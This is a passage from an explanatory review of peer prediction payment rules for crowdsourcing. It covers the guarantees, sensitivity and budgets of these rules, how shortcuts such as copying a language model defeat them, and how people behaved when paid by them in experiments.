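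When workers care only about average pay and the top prize alone is enough to cover costs, the cheapest scheme gives everything to the winner. If workers strongly dislike making a loss, the cheapest scheme refunds the cost of effort to a group near the top, pays the winner extra, and gives the rest nothing. The scheme should also have more winners if workers dislike risk.

In Zhang and Schoenebeck's simulations, 52 workers each labelled 100 items, making mistakes in patterns estimated from real crowdsourcing data. Paying by rank was much cheaper than linear pay at almost every level of effort. The saving was greatest for rules whose scores have no lower limit.

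Tournaments also beat flat pay in a simple model of two reviewers in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026). In the tournament, a reviewer works hard if the prize, multiplied by the resulting increase in their chance of winning, exceeds the cost of the work. Under flat pay, a reviewer works hard only if doing so costs them nothing extra.

### Why honesty on average is not enough

When pay isn't linear in the score, a worker no longer aims for the highest average score. Suppose the requester uses the 1/prior rule on ten moderation items, paying 5 points for a match on "problem" and 1.25 for a match on "fine", and gives a bonus to anyone with at least 20 points. An honest worker averages 12.5 points and reaches 20 about 5% of the time. A worker who says "problem" about everything averages 10 points but reaches 20 with four matches, which happens about 12% of the time.

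Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. A rule is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, when peers are honest, an honest worker is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. A rule has this property exactly when honesty is best for everyone who prefers higher scores, whatever their attitude to risk and however scores are converted into pay. The guarantee also covers students who care only about whether they get an A or a B.

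They find that no existing rule gives this guarantee for every kind of signal. Output agreement comes closest, giving it whenever signals are self-dominating. It scores each item 1 or 0, so raising the average score is the same as raising the chance of a 1.

Correlated agreement can fail to motivate effort even with two possible answers. Say two workers label the same two items, and the requester uses each item once to reward agreement and once as the comparison. An honest worker gets −1, the lowest possible score, if they see different signals on the two items and the peer disagrees about both. This happens about 3% of the time in the moderation example. A worker who always says "fine" scores exactly 0, so someone who would lose their account for a very low score may prefer to do that without looking at the items. The determinant rule has the same weakness, because honest workers sometimes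 score below 0 and lazy ones never do.

### Lotteries

Miller and colleagues suggested paying workers who dislike risk with lottery tickets, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who wants a higher score. The requester rescales the score so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1, then uses the result as the worker's chance of winning a fixed prize. Since the worker either wins the prize or doesn't, only the chance of winning matters to them, and that chance is highest when their average score is highest.

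The drawback is noise, because a worker who has carefully labelled 100 items ends up with a single win or loss. Using one lottery for output agreement on *n* items divides the sensitivity by √*n*, so with 100 items it falls from 1.87 to 0.19.

Zhang and colleagues recover part of the loss by dividing the items into groups, scoring each group and holding a lottery for it. With *K* groups, the sensitivity is √*K* times that of a single lottery. The groups can't overlap, because reusing items would break the guarantee.

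The Peer Truth Serum needs only one item per lottery. In the moderation example, a match on "problem" always wins because it earns the top payment of 5, and a match on "fine" wins one time in four. Over 100 items, the lotteries lower the sensitivity from 2.04 to 1.15. The reduction is larger when the rarest answer is rarer.

Correlated agreement loses more. Each score uses two items, one only as a comparison, which keeps workers honest but doesn't reveal effort. With 100 items, the requester runs 50 lotteries and the sensitivity is 0.57. When there are only two possible answers, the requester can skip the lotteries as long as the pairs of items don't overlap, which raises the sensitivity to 1.01.

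### Enforced agreement

Zhang and colleagues also propose *enforced agreement*, a rule that doesn't need lotteries. The requester decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a worker's batch. If the worker gives one answer too often, the requester changes some of those reports, chosen at random, to the other answer. The requester then pays for matches, as under output agreement.

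Suppose a worker labels 100 moderation items and the requester adjusts the reports so that 80 say "fine" and 20 say "problem". If an honest worker reports 83 "fine", the requester changes three of them to "problem". Honest workers still match their peers on 75% of items, compared with 76% under output agreement. A worker who reports "fine" for every item has 20 random reports changed and matches on only 68%, compared with 80% under output agreement.

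Misreporting can only lower a worker's chances of a match. Because the totals are fixed, the final answers can differ from what honesty would have produced only in pairs, with one item the worker saw as "fine" marked "problem" and one they saw as "problem" marked "fine". Honest answers to these two items would have matched with probability 0.85 for "fine" and 0.40 for "problem". After the swap, those probabilities fall to 0.60 for the "fine" answer and 0.15 for the "problem" answer. The argument needs only two possible answers and self-predicting signals, and it holds for any totals the requester chooses. Choosing 50 of each also works, though it changes many more honest reports.

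This proof, like the one for the determinant rule, treats all items that look "fine" as interchangeable. If some are more doubtful than others, a worker who expects the requester to change three reports has a reason to change the three most doubtful ones first.

With three or more possible answers, the guarantee usually fails. With three, it holds only if, for each answer, workers who saw either of the other two think a peer is equally likely to have given it. Star ratings would rarely meet this condition, since someone who saw four stars is more likely to expect a peer to give five than someone who saw one star. When the guarantee fails, a requester who knows how workers' signals are related can still change reports so that honesty is best on average.

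### What the rules cost

Zhang and colleagues rank output agreement first for sensitivity, followed by enforced agreement, the Peer Truth Serum and correlated agreement. Rules higher in this ranking generally assume more about signals.

The table applies their formulas to the moderation example, with 100 items per worker and honest peers. Looking at an item costs the worker 1 cent, or $1 per batch. The requester pays a bonus to workers who reach a fixed score, which an honest worker does a quarter of the time. The dollar amounts are based on a bell-curve approximation of the scores.

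| Rule | What signals must be | Sensitivity | Bonus needed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Self-dominating | 1.87 | No bonus works | – |
| Enforced agreement, 80 "fine" | Self-predicting, two answers | 1.84 | $4.10 | $1.02 |
| Enforced agreement, 50 "fine" | Self-predicting, two answers | 1.25 | $4.49 | $1.12 |
| Peer Truth Serum with lotteries | Self-predicting | 1.15 | $4.62 | $1.16 |
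| Correlated agreement with lotteries | Any | 0.57 | $7.00 | $1.75 |

Output agreement has the highest sensitivity, but that figure compares looking with guessing in proportion, and always saying "fine" beats both.

With linear pay, enforced agreement would have to pay 13.9 cents per match, an average of $10.44 for the same dollar's worth of work. The bonus cuts this average by about 90%, but three quarters of the workers who do everything right get no bonus, which many of them will find unfair.

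Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on patterns of agreement from two real datasets. In one, people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise, and in the other they chose among four sentiment labels for tweets. With two possible answers, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules that give the stronger guarantee, except when the more common answer made up less than about 53% of signals, where the Peer Truth Serum was more sensitive. Enforcing equal numbers, which requires no knowledge of the website, also beat the Peer Truth Serum in most settings. With four answers, the Peer Truth Serum with lotteries was the most sensitive rule that kept the guarantee.

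They then simulated budgets using the chemistry data. Fifty workers labelled 50 items each, five workers saw each item, and a worker's cost of effort rose with the square of the effort. For rules that are truthful only on average, the simulated requester used the cheapest linear payments. For rules with the stronger guarantee, the requester paid a bonus for scoring above a threshold, set so that a quarter of workers would exceed it. More sensitive rules needed smaller budgets, and enforced agreement needed the smallest, especially when the requester enforced the true frequencies. The advantage of threshold bonuses over linear pay grew with the effort the requester wanted.

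The threshold has to be a fixed score. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover a tournament, such as a bonus for the top quarter of workers. Each worker's answers also affect their peers' scores, so a lie that lowers a worker's own score might still improve their rank.

A tournament can also reward lies that make a score more erratic, because a worker who wants to come first needs an unusually good score. To counter this, Zhang and Schoenebeck add random noise to everyone's score before ranking. With enough noise, a slightly more erratic score hardly improves a worker's chances, while a lower average still hurts them. This works if honesty gives a strictly higher average score than any lie, but the noise lowers the sensitivity and raises the budget. In their simulations, which could test only the lies they had thought of, most rules needed little noise, and paying by rank stayed much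 cheaper than linear pay even with the noise.

### Measuring a rule in checked answers

Sensitivity ranks the rules, but a requester would find a figure like 1.84 hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues therefore convert it into a rule's *spot-check equivalence*, the share of tasks that a requester would have to check at random against the truth to motivate workers equally well. A value of 1 means the rule is as good as checking every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random.

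In the moderation example, the requester could instead check some of each worker's 100 items with an expert, paying one point for each answer found correct and nothing for the rest. The requester would need to check about 57% of items to match the sensitivity of enforced agreement with the true frequencies, about 32% to match the Peer Truth Serum with lotteries, and about 10% to match correlated agreement with lotteries. Avoiding these checks saves a lot of money if an expert's answer costs several times as much as a worker's.

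Xu and colleagues also connect sensitivity to fairness. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) proposed judging rules by how fairly they reward people after the fact, measured by the correlation between workers' scores and the quality of their reports. Xu and colleagues prove that, with many workers and bell-shaped scores, this correlation and sensitivity always rank rules in the same order. A requester who has a dataset with known answers can therefore estimate a rule's strength from the correlation. Without known answers, the requester can deliberately spoil some of a worker's reports and see how far the score falls.

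In one set of simulations, 50 workers labelled the sentiment of tweets, with accuracy and answer frequencies taken from real data. When workers made 60% of the maximum effort, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum were as effective as checking more than 60% of the tasks. Correlated agreement and rules based on shared information were as effective as checking slightly less than 50%. The determinant rule has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but it did badly because its scores are so noisy.

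All the rules worked much less well when workers made little effort, because careless peers' answers are a poor standard of comparison. The rules are therefore better at keeping a hard-working crowd careful than at improving a careless one. Giving each worker more tasks helped correlated agreement and the shared-information rules, which have to estimate how answers are related, but made no difference to output agreement or the Peer Truth Serum.

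Output agreement's high score in these simulations needs careful interpretation because Xu and colleagues assume that workers report what they see. The four answers in their data were also about equally common, and careful workers were right between 67% and 87% of the time. Unlike in the moderation example, workers therefore had no popular answer they could give to match others regardless of what they saw.

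Their results seem to contradict Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who argued in 2016 that adding peer prediction to spot checks makes things worse. Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions that Gao and colleagues make. The first is that payments are added up item by item instead of set by a tournament. The second is that the payment for each checked answer is fixed, although a requester could check fewer items and pay more for each. The third is that workers who make no effort all notice the same superficial thing, such as an essay's formatting, and so agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues dispute the first two assumptions but accept that the third describes many real jobs. For example, people comparing two replies from a language model can judge which sounds more authoritative far more easily than which is true.

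## When workers differ, coordinate or take shortcuts

Most of the rules assume that workers are interchangeable, that the items in a batch look alike before anyone studies them, and that workers can coordinate only on what they see when they study an item. All three assumptions can fail on real crowdsourcing sites, and failure of the third does the most damage.

### Workers with different standards

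Suppose poor, ordinary and excellent items are equally common, and every worker can tell them apart perfectly. Harsh workers give them one, two and three stars, while generous workers give them two, three and four.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two harsh workers always match on the same item and match a third of the time on different items, so each earns 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 on average. A harsh worker and a generous one never match on the same item but match two times in nine on different items, so each averages −0.22, less than the 0 they would average by guessing. If 60% of peers are generous, a harsh worker averages 0.13 by reporting honestly and 0.31 by adding a star to every rating.

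Correlated agreement partly fixes this problem, because it counts two answers as agreeing whenever they occur together more often than they would by chance. If half of the workers are harsh, a table built from everyone's reports counts one star as agreeing with two, and three as agreeing with four. Honest workers then earn 0.33. But the rule no longer rewards workers for distinguishing one star from two, and a worker who sees an ordinary item earns the same for any answer. A requester who knew which workers were harsh could use a separate table for mixed pairs, in which a harsh worker's two stars agree with a generous worker's three. Every honest pair would then earn 0.67.

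A separate table for every pair of workers would need far too much data, since 50 workers form 1,225 pairs. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, instead sort workers who behave alike into a few groups, which they learn from the reports. Five groups need only 15 tables. The guarantee is then only approximate, so some other joint behaviour may pay slightly more than honesty. Agarwal and colleagues found this margin reasonable on real data, even with few groups. The determinant rule lets workers differ without grouping them, but it would pay nothing on average here, because there are only three kinds of item and at least four possible ratings.

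Workers may also differ in the kind of answer they can give. A trained forecaster can put a probability on rain, while most people can say only whether rain is likely. Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, point out that asking everyone for a probability confuses workers who can't give one, while asking everyone for a yes or no loses much of what the others know. If workers may choose the form of their answer, some will choose whichever form pays more.

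Han and colleagues design two rules that make it an equilibrium for workers to answer honestly in their own form, even though the requester doesn't know who the experts are or how many there are. They start from existing payments such as one by Kong and Schoenebeck, for two people who report probabilities *a* and *b* for an event whose prior probability is *P*:

log( *ab* / *P* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (1 − *P*) )

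In the moderation example, *P* is 0.2 and a worker who sees "problem" believes 0.6. If two workers both report 0.6, the expression in the brackets is 0.36/0.2 + 0.16/0.8 = 2. This is also the ratio of how often two workers both see "problem" (8% of items) to how often they would by chance (4%). The payment depends only on probabilities, so a requester can convert a click on "problem" into 0.6 and score it against an expert's 0.9. The conversion requires knowing how accurate each type of worker is, which Han and colleagues assume everybody knows.

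### Items that are not alike

Multi-task rules can go wrong when the items in a batch have different typical answers. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* is motivated by a mapping platform whose users answer questions about places, such as "Is this restaurant noisy?" or "Does it serve wine?"

Suppose visitors are evenly split on whether a restaurant is noisy, and two of them give the same answer 60% of the time. On each of the other questions in the batch, 90% of visitors say "yes", so one visitor's answer to one of these questions matches another visitor's answer to a different one 82% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay honest visitors an average of 0.60 − 0.82 = −0.22 on the noise question, while two people who always say "yes" would earn 0.

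For each question, the repaired rule builds a table comparing how often a pair of answers occurs on that question with how often it would occur across the comparison questions.

| Answers | On the noise question | Across the comparison questions | Counts as agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 0.30 | 0.81 | No |
| First "yes", second "no" | 0.20 | 0.09 | Yes |
| First "no", second "yes" | 0.20 | 0.09 | Yes |
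| Both "no" | 0.30 | 0.01 | Yes |

Honest visitors now earn 0.70 − 0.19 = 0.51. If each person uses the same strategy for every question, no other combination of strategies pays more on average, and any combination in which someone ignores the place pays less. Still, it looks odd to pay two people for disagreeing about the noise, and few workers would guess the reason.

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* tests the repaired rule on answer patterns from about 20,900 kinds of question on such a platform, treating the recorded answers as honest. The simulations assume that 80% of users are honest and that the rest all guess or all give one fixed answer. Under the repaired rule, honest answers earned more than guesses or fixed answers in all 204 combinations of region and type of business. Under the Peer Truth Serum and the square root rule, which were designed for similar items, guesses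 sometimes earned more than honest answers.

The assumption that people use one strategy for every question can fail, because people can read the questions and choose a strategy for each. Two people who say "no" to the noise question and "yes" to all the others earn 1 on the noise question without visiting the restaurant, about twice what honest visitors earn. Ordinary batches of images or essays also have features that everyone notices without effort, and workers could use these to coordinate in the same way.

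### Shortcuts that workers share

Suppose a fifth of the images on the website contain text in capital letters. Workers can spot the capitals at a glance, but capitals have nothing to do with whether an image breaks the website's rules. If workers all answer "problem" when they see capitals and "fine" otherwise, they agree on every image, but their answers vary from one image to the next. Payment rules that penalise workers for repeating one answer therefore fail to detect this shortcut.

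| Average score under each rule | All look and report honestly | All use the capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Peer Truth Serum, frequencies from the reports, less 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Square root agreement | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| Shannon's mutual information | 0.028 | 0.50 |
| Determinant squared | 0.0016 | 0.0256 |

Every rule in the table pays more for the shortcut, and the rules with the strongest guarantees favour it by the largest factors. Those guarantees assume that a report can only be a garbled version of the signal the requester wants, but workers who take the shortcut report a different signal, the capital letters. The shortcut is also an equilibrium. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a worker who looks properly while everyone else judges by the capital letters earns 0 on average.

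In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment rule can avoid this problem without information about how honest signals are distributed. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without reading closely. Of any two kinds of signal that a rule can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other on average. That one could be the shortcut, because the requester sees only reports and can't tell which signal they came from. In that case every worker prefers the shortcut, since it also saves the effort of looking.

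A requester who knows the distribution has some defence against shortcuts. Jurca and Faltings's three-peer rule pays nothing to a unanimous group, and workers who all follow the capitals are always unanimous. But if workers applied a shortcut unevenly, and their reports agreed exactly as often as honest ones, the rule would pay them as much as honest workers. Gao and colleagues leave such rules aside because they think requesters will almost never know the distribution.

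The theorem doesn't predict how often workers will find a shortcut. To settle on the same one, strangers who can't talk need a feature that they all notice and an obvious way to turn it into an answer. Treating long essays as good is more obvious than treating capital letters as a violation, so the danger is greater in grading than in the moderation example.

### Occasional checks instead of comparisons with peers

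If the requester can get an expert's answer for some items, workers can't rely on a shortcut. For the items the expert doesn't check, the requester could use a peer prediction rule or pay a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction can require more expert checks than fixed payment, even though it seems to add an incentive.

In the moderation example, suppose a worker earns 1 on a checked item for matching the expert, and loses 1 if their answer to one item matches the expert's answer to another. Honest workers average 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16 on checked items, and workers who follow the capitals average 0. Suppose also that the effort of looking at an item is equivalent to losing 0.04 in pay.

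If unchecked items earn fixed pay, looking at an item is worthwhile for a worker when the requester checks at least 0.04/0.16 = 25% of items, whatever the other workers do.

Now suppose that the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the unchecked items, and checks a share *p*. Workers earn, on average per item:

- if all are honest: 0.16*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) − 0.04
- if all use the shortcut: 0.32(1 − *p*)

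Honesty pays more only if *p* is above 70%. Getting a single worker to abandon the shortcut while everyone else keeps using it requires checking 75% of items. Adding peer prediction therefore nearly triples the number of checks needed, because the checks must outweigh what the rule pays for the shortcut.

The general theorem applies whenever the shortcut would be an equilibrium and pay more than honesty even if looking took no effort and nobody checked the answers. Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this holds for every rule they know of that works without the prior.

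The comparison depends on what one expects workers to do. If they start out honest and never try a shortcut, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs no checks in this example, because looking earns 0.08 and costs 0.04. Gao and colleagues ask for enough checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, which is reasonable for a requester who can't see which equilibrium the workers are in.

Xu and colleagues dispute other parts of this argument, but not the threat from shared shortcuts. Later work has tried two ways around these shortcuts. One is to give many workers a reason to be honest by checking only a few. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016), workers form a tree in which the requester checks those at the top and each worker supervises several others. The checks give workers at the top a reason to be honest, so those below them face honest supervisors, and so on down the tree. If each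 worker supervised ten others, checking ten people would cover 1,110 people on three levels. Workers can differ in how much effort accuracy takes, as long as they are proficient on average. Gao and colleagues point out that in a similar design, workers have to know which level they are on.

The other way, proposed in Kong and Schoenebeck's *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), is to pay only for information that goes beyond the shortcut. They assume that careful workers also know what careless ones know. For example, someone who has read an essay also knows how long it is. Their rule pays careful workers for predicting what the careless ones will say, so workers gain from having both kinds of information.

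### When the shortcut is a language model

Workers who paste their tasks into the same language model get answers that are often right, agree with one another, and take almost no effort. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this shortcut by asking a model the same questions.

Their *conditioned* version of correlated agreement works as follows:

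1. The requester gets a language model's answer to each item, or to a sample of the items.
2. The requester sorts the items by that answer, so that all the items the model calls "problem" are in one group and all those it calls "fine" are in another.
3. Within each group, the requester scores workers by correlated agreement, comparing a match on one item with matches on other items in the same group.

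A worker who copies the model gives nearly the same answer to every item in a group, and so agrees with other copiers about as often on different items as on the same one. The two parts of the score therefore almost cancel.

Suppose a model leans towards "problem" on half of the moderation items that break the rules and on one in eight of those that don't. Each time someone asks, the model has a 5% chance of giving the opposite answer, so the answers the requester gets don't quite match the ones the workers get.

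| Average score of a pair | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the requester's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both look and report honestly | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Both copy the model | 0.259 | 0.070 |
| One is honest, the other copies | 0.054 | 0.014 |

Without the adjustment, copying pays more than three times as much as honest work. The adjustment makes two copiers earn slightly less than two honest workers, and a copier among honest workers earn very little. But copying takes no effort, so the requester still needs to scale the payments up, and if the model were slightly less predictable, copying would again pay more than honest work.

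Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way workers can combine their own opinion with the model's, including saying "problem" if either they or the model thinks so. It requires the requester's copy to account for nearly all of the agreement between workers' copies, and nearly all of the relationship between those copies and the truth. The weaker guarantee covers workers who do some items properly and copy or guess the rest. It requires only that, after the adjustment, two honest workers share more information than either two copiers or an honest worker and a copier.

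They tested these conditions with five language models and two real datasets. The first contained 3,459 social media comments about political news, each labelled by five Mechanical Turk workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The second contained 10,461 comparisons between two language model answers, rated on a five-point scale by people recruited through Prolific. The condition for the stronger guarantee generally failed, because two answers from the same model stayed related even after the adjustment. The condition for the weaker guarantee generally held when the requester used the same model as the cheaters. When the requester used a different model, much more of the relationship with honest answers often remained.

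To test detection, they replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of the crowd copied GPT-4, up to a fifth guessed, and up to a fifth gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often a randomly chosen genuine worker would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The third column gives results for a standard statistical method that estimates each worker's error rates and the true answers together.

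| Data | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Error-rate estimation | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

In the first three rows, conditioning hardly improves on ordinary correlated agreement, but the gain is large for preferences and larger still in bad cases. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or lower on preferences, so it ranked cheaters above genuine workers more often than not. The equivalent figure for the conditioned score was 0.77. Conditioning beat correlated agreement in almost every setting with model answers for half of the questions, and sometimes with answers for a fifth. A requester who doesn't know which model workers use can condition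 on several and take each worker's lowest score.

The method has limits that matter more as models improve. The older methods can do better if cheaters are few or each uses a different model, because such cheaters already stand out from the crowd. The study tested five models from 2024 or earlier, and workers now have much better ones. If a model is far more accurate than people, the agreement left among people after the adjustment may come mostly from shared mistakes, and the score would reward those. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for subjective questions, or others where human judgement is the standard. The cheaters in the tests were simulated, so the results don't show how people would respond if their pay depended on the score.

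### Impressions finer than the answers

Problems can also arise when workers take no shortcuts, because what they see is more detailed than the answers they can choose from. Frongillo and colleagues showed that under output agreement, the line workers draw between "high" and "low" drifts until everybody gives the same answer. They find that more sophisticated rules prevent this but still don't let the requester decide where the line goes.

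In their example, impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0. Suppose the requester tells workers to answer "high" above a line at 0.1 and "low" below it. A worker whose impression is 0.09 should say "low", but thinks a peer has a 48% chance of being above the line, while only 47% of all impressions are. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards agreement beyond what the overall rate predicts, so "high" pays slightly better. As workers just below the line switch to "high", the line moves down until it reaches 0. A line that starts below 0 moves up to 0. Half of the items then get each answer, whatever standard the requester announced. A requester who wanted workers to flag only the worst 5% of images would end up with 50% flagged.

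The determinant rule and the rule based on shadow forecasts settle at the same point in this example. If the curve is lopsided, the line moves towards the longer tail, but the requester still can't choose where it falls. There is a choice only if items fall into distinct clusters and workers make only small errors. With three clusters, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has two stable lines, one in each gap between clusters.

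Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detail than the requester needs and simplifying the answers afterwards. Suppose workers choose among four grades, and the requester uses correlated agreement with a fixed table in which each grade agrees with itself and its neighbours. In the bell-curve example, the three lines between the grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The requester can then count only the top grade as "high", or the top two, or the top three, which labels about 30%, 50% or 70% of items "high". This gives the requester more choice than before, but the available lines still depend on how impressions are spread, which the requester may not know.

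### Rankings

Asking workers to rank items avoids the need for a line. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple payment for rankings. For every pair of items, a worker earns a point for each peer who puts the two in the same order and loses a point for each peer who reverses them. If Ann ranks three replies A, B, C and Bob ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns 1 point.

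This is output agreement applied to comparisons, and it works where output agreement on single items fails. In the moderation example, suppose the requester asks which of two images is worse, and a worker sees a problem in the first image and none in the second. The chance that a peer sees the same thing is 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the chance that a peer sees the reverse is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. If peers who see no difference toss a coin, the worker expects to match 62.5% of the time by telling the truth and 37.5% by lying. Neither "the first is worse" nor "the second is worse" is the more popular answer, so workers have no common answer to give in place of the truth.

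Chen and colleagues prove that ranking honestly is a worker's best reply to honest peers under two main conditions. The items must be interchangeable before anyone looks at them, and each worker's impressions must be more likely to put two items in the right order than in the wrong one. Workers can differ in accuracy, and their impressions can have any level of detail.

The rule is also stochastically dominant truthful, so the guarantee covers workers who dislike risk or are aiming for a bonus. The proof starts with a dishonest ranking and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, one pair at a time. Each swap changes only one comparison and improves the worker's chances of reaching any given score.

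The rule also works for tiers such as "accept", "borderline" and "reject", if the requester fixes how many items go in each. With only two tiers, it is equivalent to enforced agreement. When there are too many items for one person, each worker can rank some of them, but the requester should then score each worker against one random peer. If the score adds up comparisons with several peers who ranked different pairs, a worker can make the worst scores less likely by lying.

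All workers could still earn the maximum by ranking the items in the order they appear on the page. The requester can prevent this by shuffling the items separately for each worker. Workers then earn strictly more if everyone is honest than under any other plan, except one where everyone reverses their ranking.

In simulations with 25 workers and 30 items, Chen and colleagues found that pay for honest rankings matched the theory's predictions. The rule was also more sensitive to a worker's accuracy than the others they tried. They then tested it on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where tastes differ and the theory's assumptions may not hold. The recorded rankings usually earned more than random ones, though not at every level of pay, and scrambling a person's ranking step by step steadily lowered their pay.

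Shuffling doesn't remove shortcuts that are part of the items themselves. Chen and colleagues give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. All the reviewers can see the institutions, so they would agree without reading the papers.

### Saboteurs and learners

Some workers may want to spoil the data even if they lose money. Suppose a share *a* of moderation workers always report the opposite of what they see. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest worker averages 0.08 × (1 − 2*a*) per item, and a saboteur loses the same amount. With 10% saboteurs, honest workers earn 0.064 per item, so the requester has to raise payments by a quarter to keep the same incentive. Under the determinant rule, these saboteurs lose nothing, because it pays as much for swapped labels as for honest ones. Schoenebeck and colleagues designed a rule in 2021 that withstands a small share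 of hostile workers.

A more common departure from theory is that people try things and repeat what pays instead of calculating equilibria. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two workers who label a long series of items with two possible answers. The requester pays them by correlated agreement, using the peer's previous answer as the comparison. Each worker can report truthfully, report the opposite, or always give the same answer.

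Feng and colleagues first show that workers who learn well in the usual sense may still never become honest. A learner has *no regret* if, in the long run, it does about as well on average as the best single strategy would have done. For any payment rule that uses a fixed number of past rounds, there are two no-regret learners who collude and never become honest.

They then consider learners whose choices depend only on how much each strategy would have earned so far. These learners favour strategies with higher totals, and almost always choose one that is far ahead. Several standard learning methods fit this description. Two such learners always end up either both honest or both reversing the labels. Once honesty has a lead, both workers choose it more often, which increases its lead. Another learner, outside this family, usually picks the best strategy so far and sometimes experiments.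 It also became honest in simulations.

The theorem requires both kinds of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. That is true of the website where half of the items break the rules, but not of the main moderation example, where two workers both see "problem" on 8% of items and each kind of disagreement occurs on 12%. The learners also know what every strategy would have earned, whereas a real worker sees only the payment for the answer they gave. The learners receive their signals without effort, so they never learn whether looking at the item is worth the effort.

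## What happened when people were paid by these rules

Real people behaved quite differently from Feng and colleagues' simulated learners in the first controlled experiment on peer prediction. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, paid players on Mechanical Turk by versions of Jurca and Faltings's rules, let them play round after round, and found that few of them stayed honest. (Gao also wrote the later paper with Wright and Leyton-Brown on shortcuts and spot checks.)

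### A game about Halloween sweets

The players read a story about trick-or-treating children who visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&Ms 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays each of them according to what they and the others claim. The sweet is the signal, the claim is the report, and the clown is the requester.

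Players worked through an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz, which 79% of those who tried it did. They played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the payment table throughout and a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each earned $1 for taking part plus their average pay per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

In this story, a player who gets M&Ms thinks another player has them too with probability 0.59. For gummy bears, the probability is 0.66. The signals are therefore self-dominating, so honesty is an equilibrium even under plain output agreement. Gao and colleagues tested that rule and three others, running just over 100 games with each.

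| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Average pay players earned | Commonest uninformative pattern by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, $1.50 for matching on M&Ms, $1.20 on gummy bears | $0.91 | $1.13 | All claim M&Ms, 46% of games |
| One peer, $1.50 for any match | $0.98 | $1.05 | All claim gummy bears, 36% of games |
| Three peers, a lone dissenter gains | $0.90 | $0.87 | Random claims, about 11% of games |
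| Three peers, unanimous groups earn $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.57 | All claim M&Ms, under 2% of games |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&Ms in every round, whatever they had received, and another third started doing so during the game. The share of games in which the whole group did this rose from 8% to about 46%. About 15% of players were honest throughout, but no more than 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

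The second rule was meant to make collusion harder by paying the same for either answer, so that neither stood out. It worked at first, and about twice as many players were honest. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, so honest players saw them claimed more often. Many noticed and gradually converged on claiming gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had done this on purpose.

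The other two rules compared each player with three others, as in Jurca and Faltings's defence against collusion. They stopped groups from settling on one answer, but no game under either rule ended with everyone honest. Under the third rule, three players could still have earned $1.50 each by always claiming one sweet while the fourth always claimed the other, but fewer than 5% of games reached that outcome. More than half of the players under this rule followed a strategy close to tossing a coin. Under the fourth rule, a quarter of players claimed M&Ms every time by the end, perhaps because the biggest payment in the table was for an M&M claim.

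For comparison, 411 people played alone and earned $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them told the truth in all 20 rounds.

These figures depend on inferring each player's strategy, since a player who gets M&Ms and claims M&Ms may be honest or may claim M&Ms every time. Gao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each player's sweets and claims to infer which of four strategies the player was probably using in each round. A simpler method, which looked for the point after which a player's claims fitted one pattern, classified the games almost identically.

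### How far the game resembles real work

The obvious objection is that honesty took the players no extra effort. They got their sweet automatically, so telling the truth was the easiest thing for a player on fixed pay to do. A moderation worker on fixed pay, by contrast, can save time by not opening the image. The experiment therefore tested fixed pay under the conditions that suit it best, as Lehmann also points out. Gao and colleagues accept this. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play, and suggest that it may suit jobs in which honesty takes much more.

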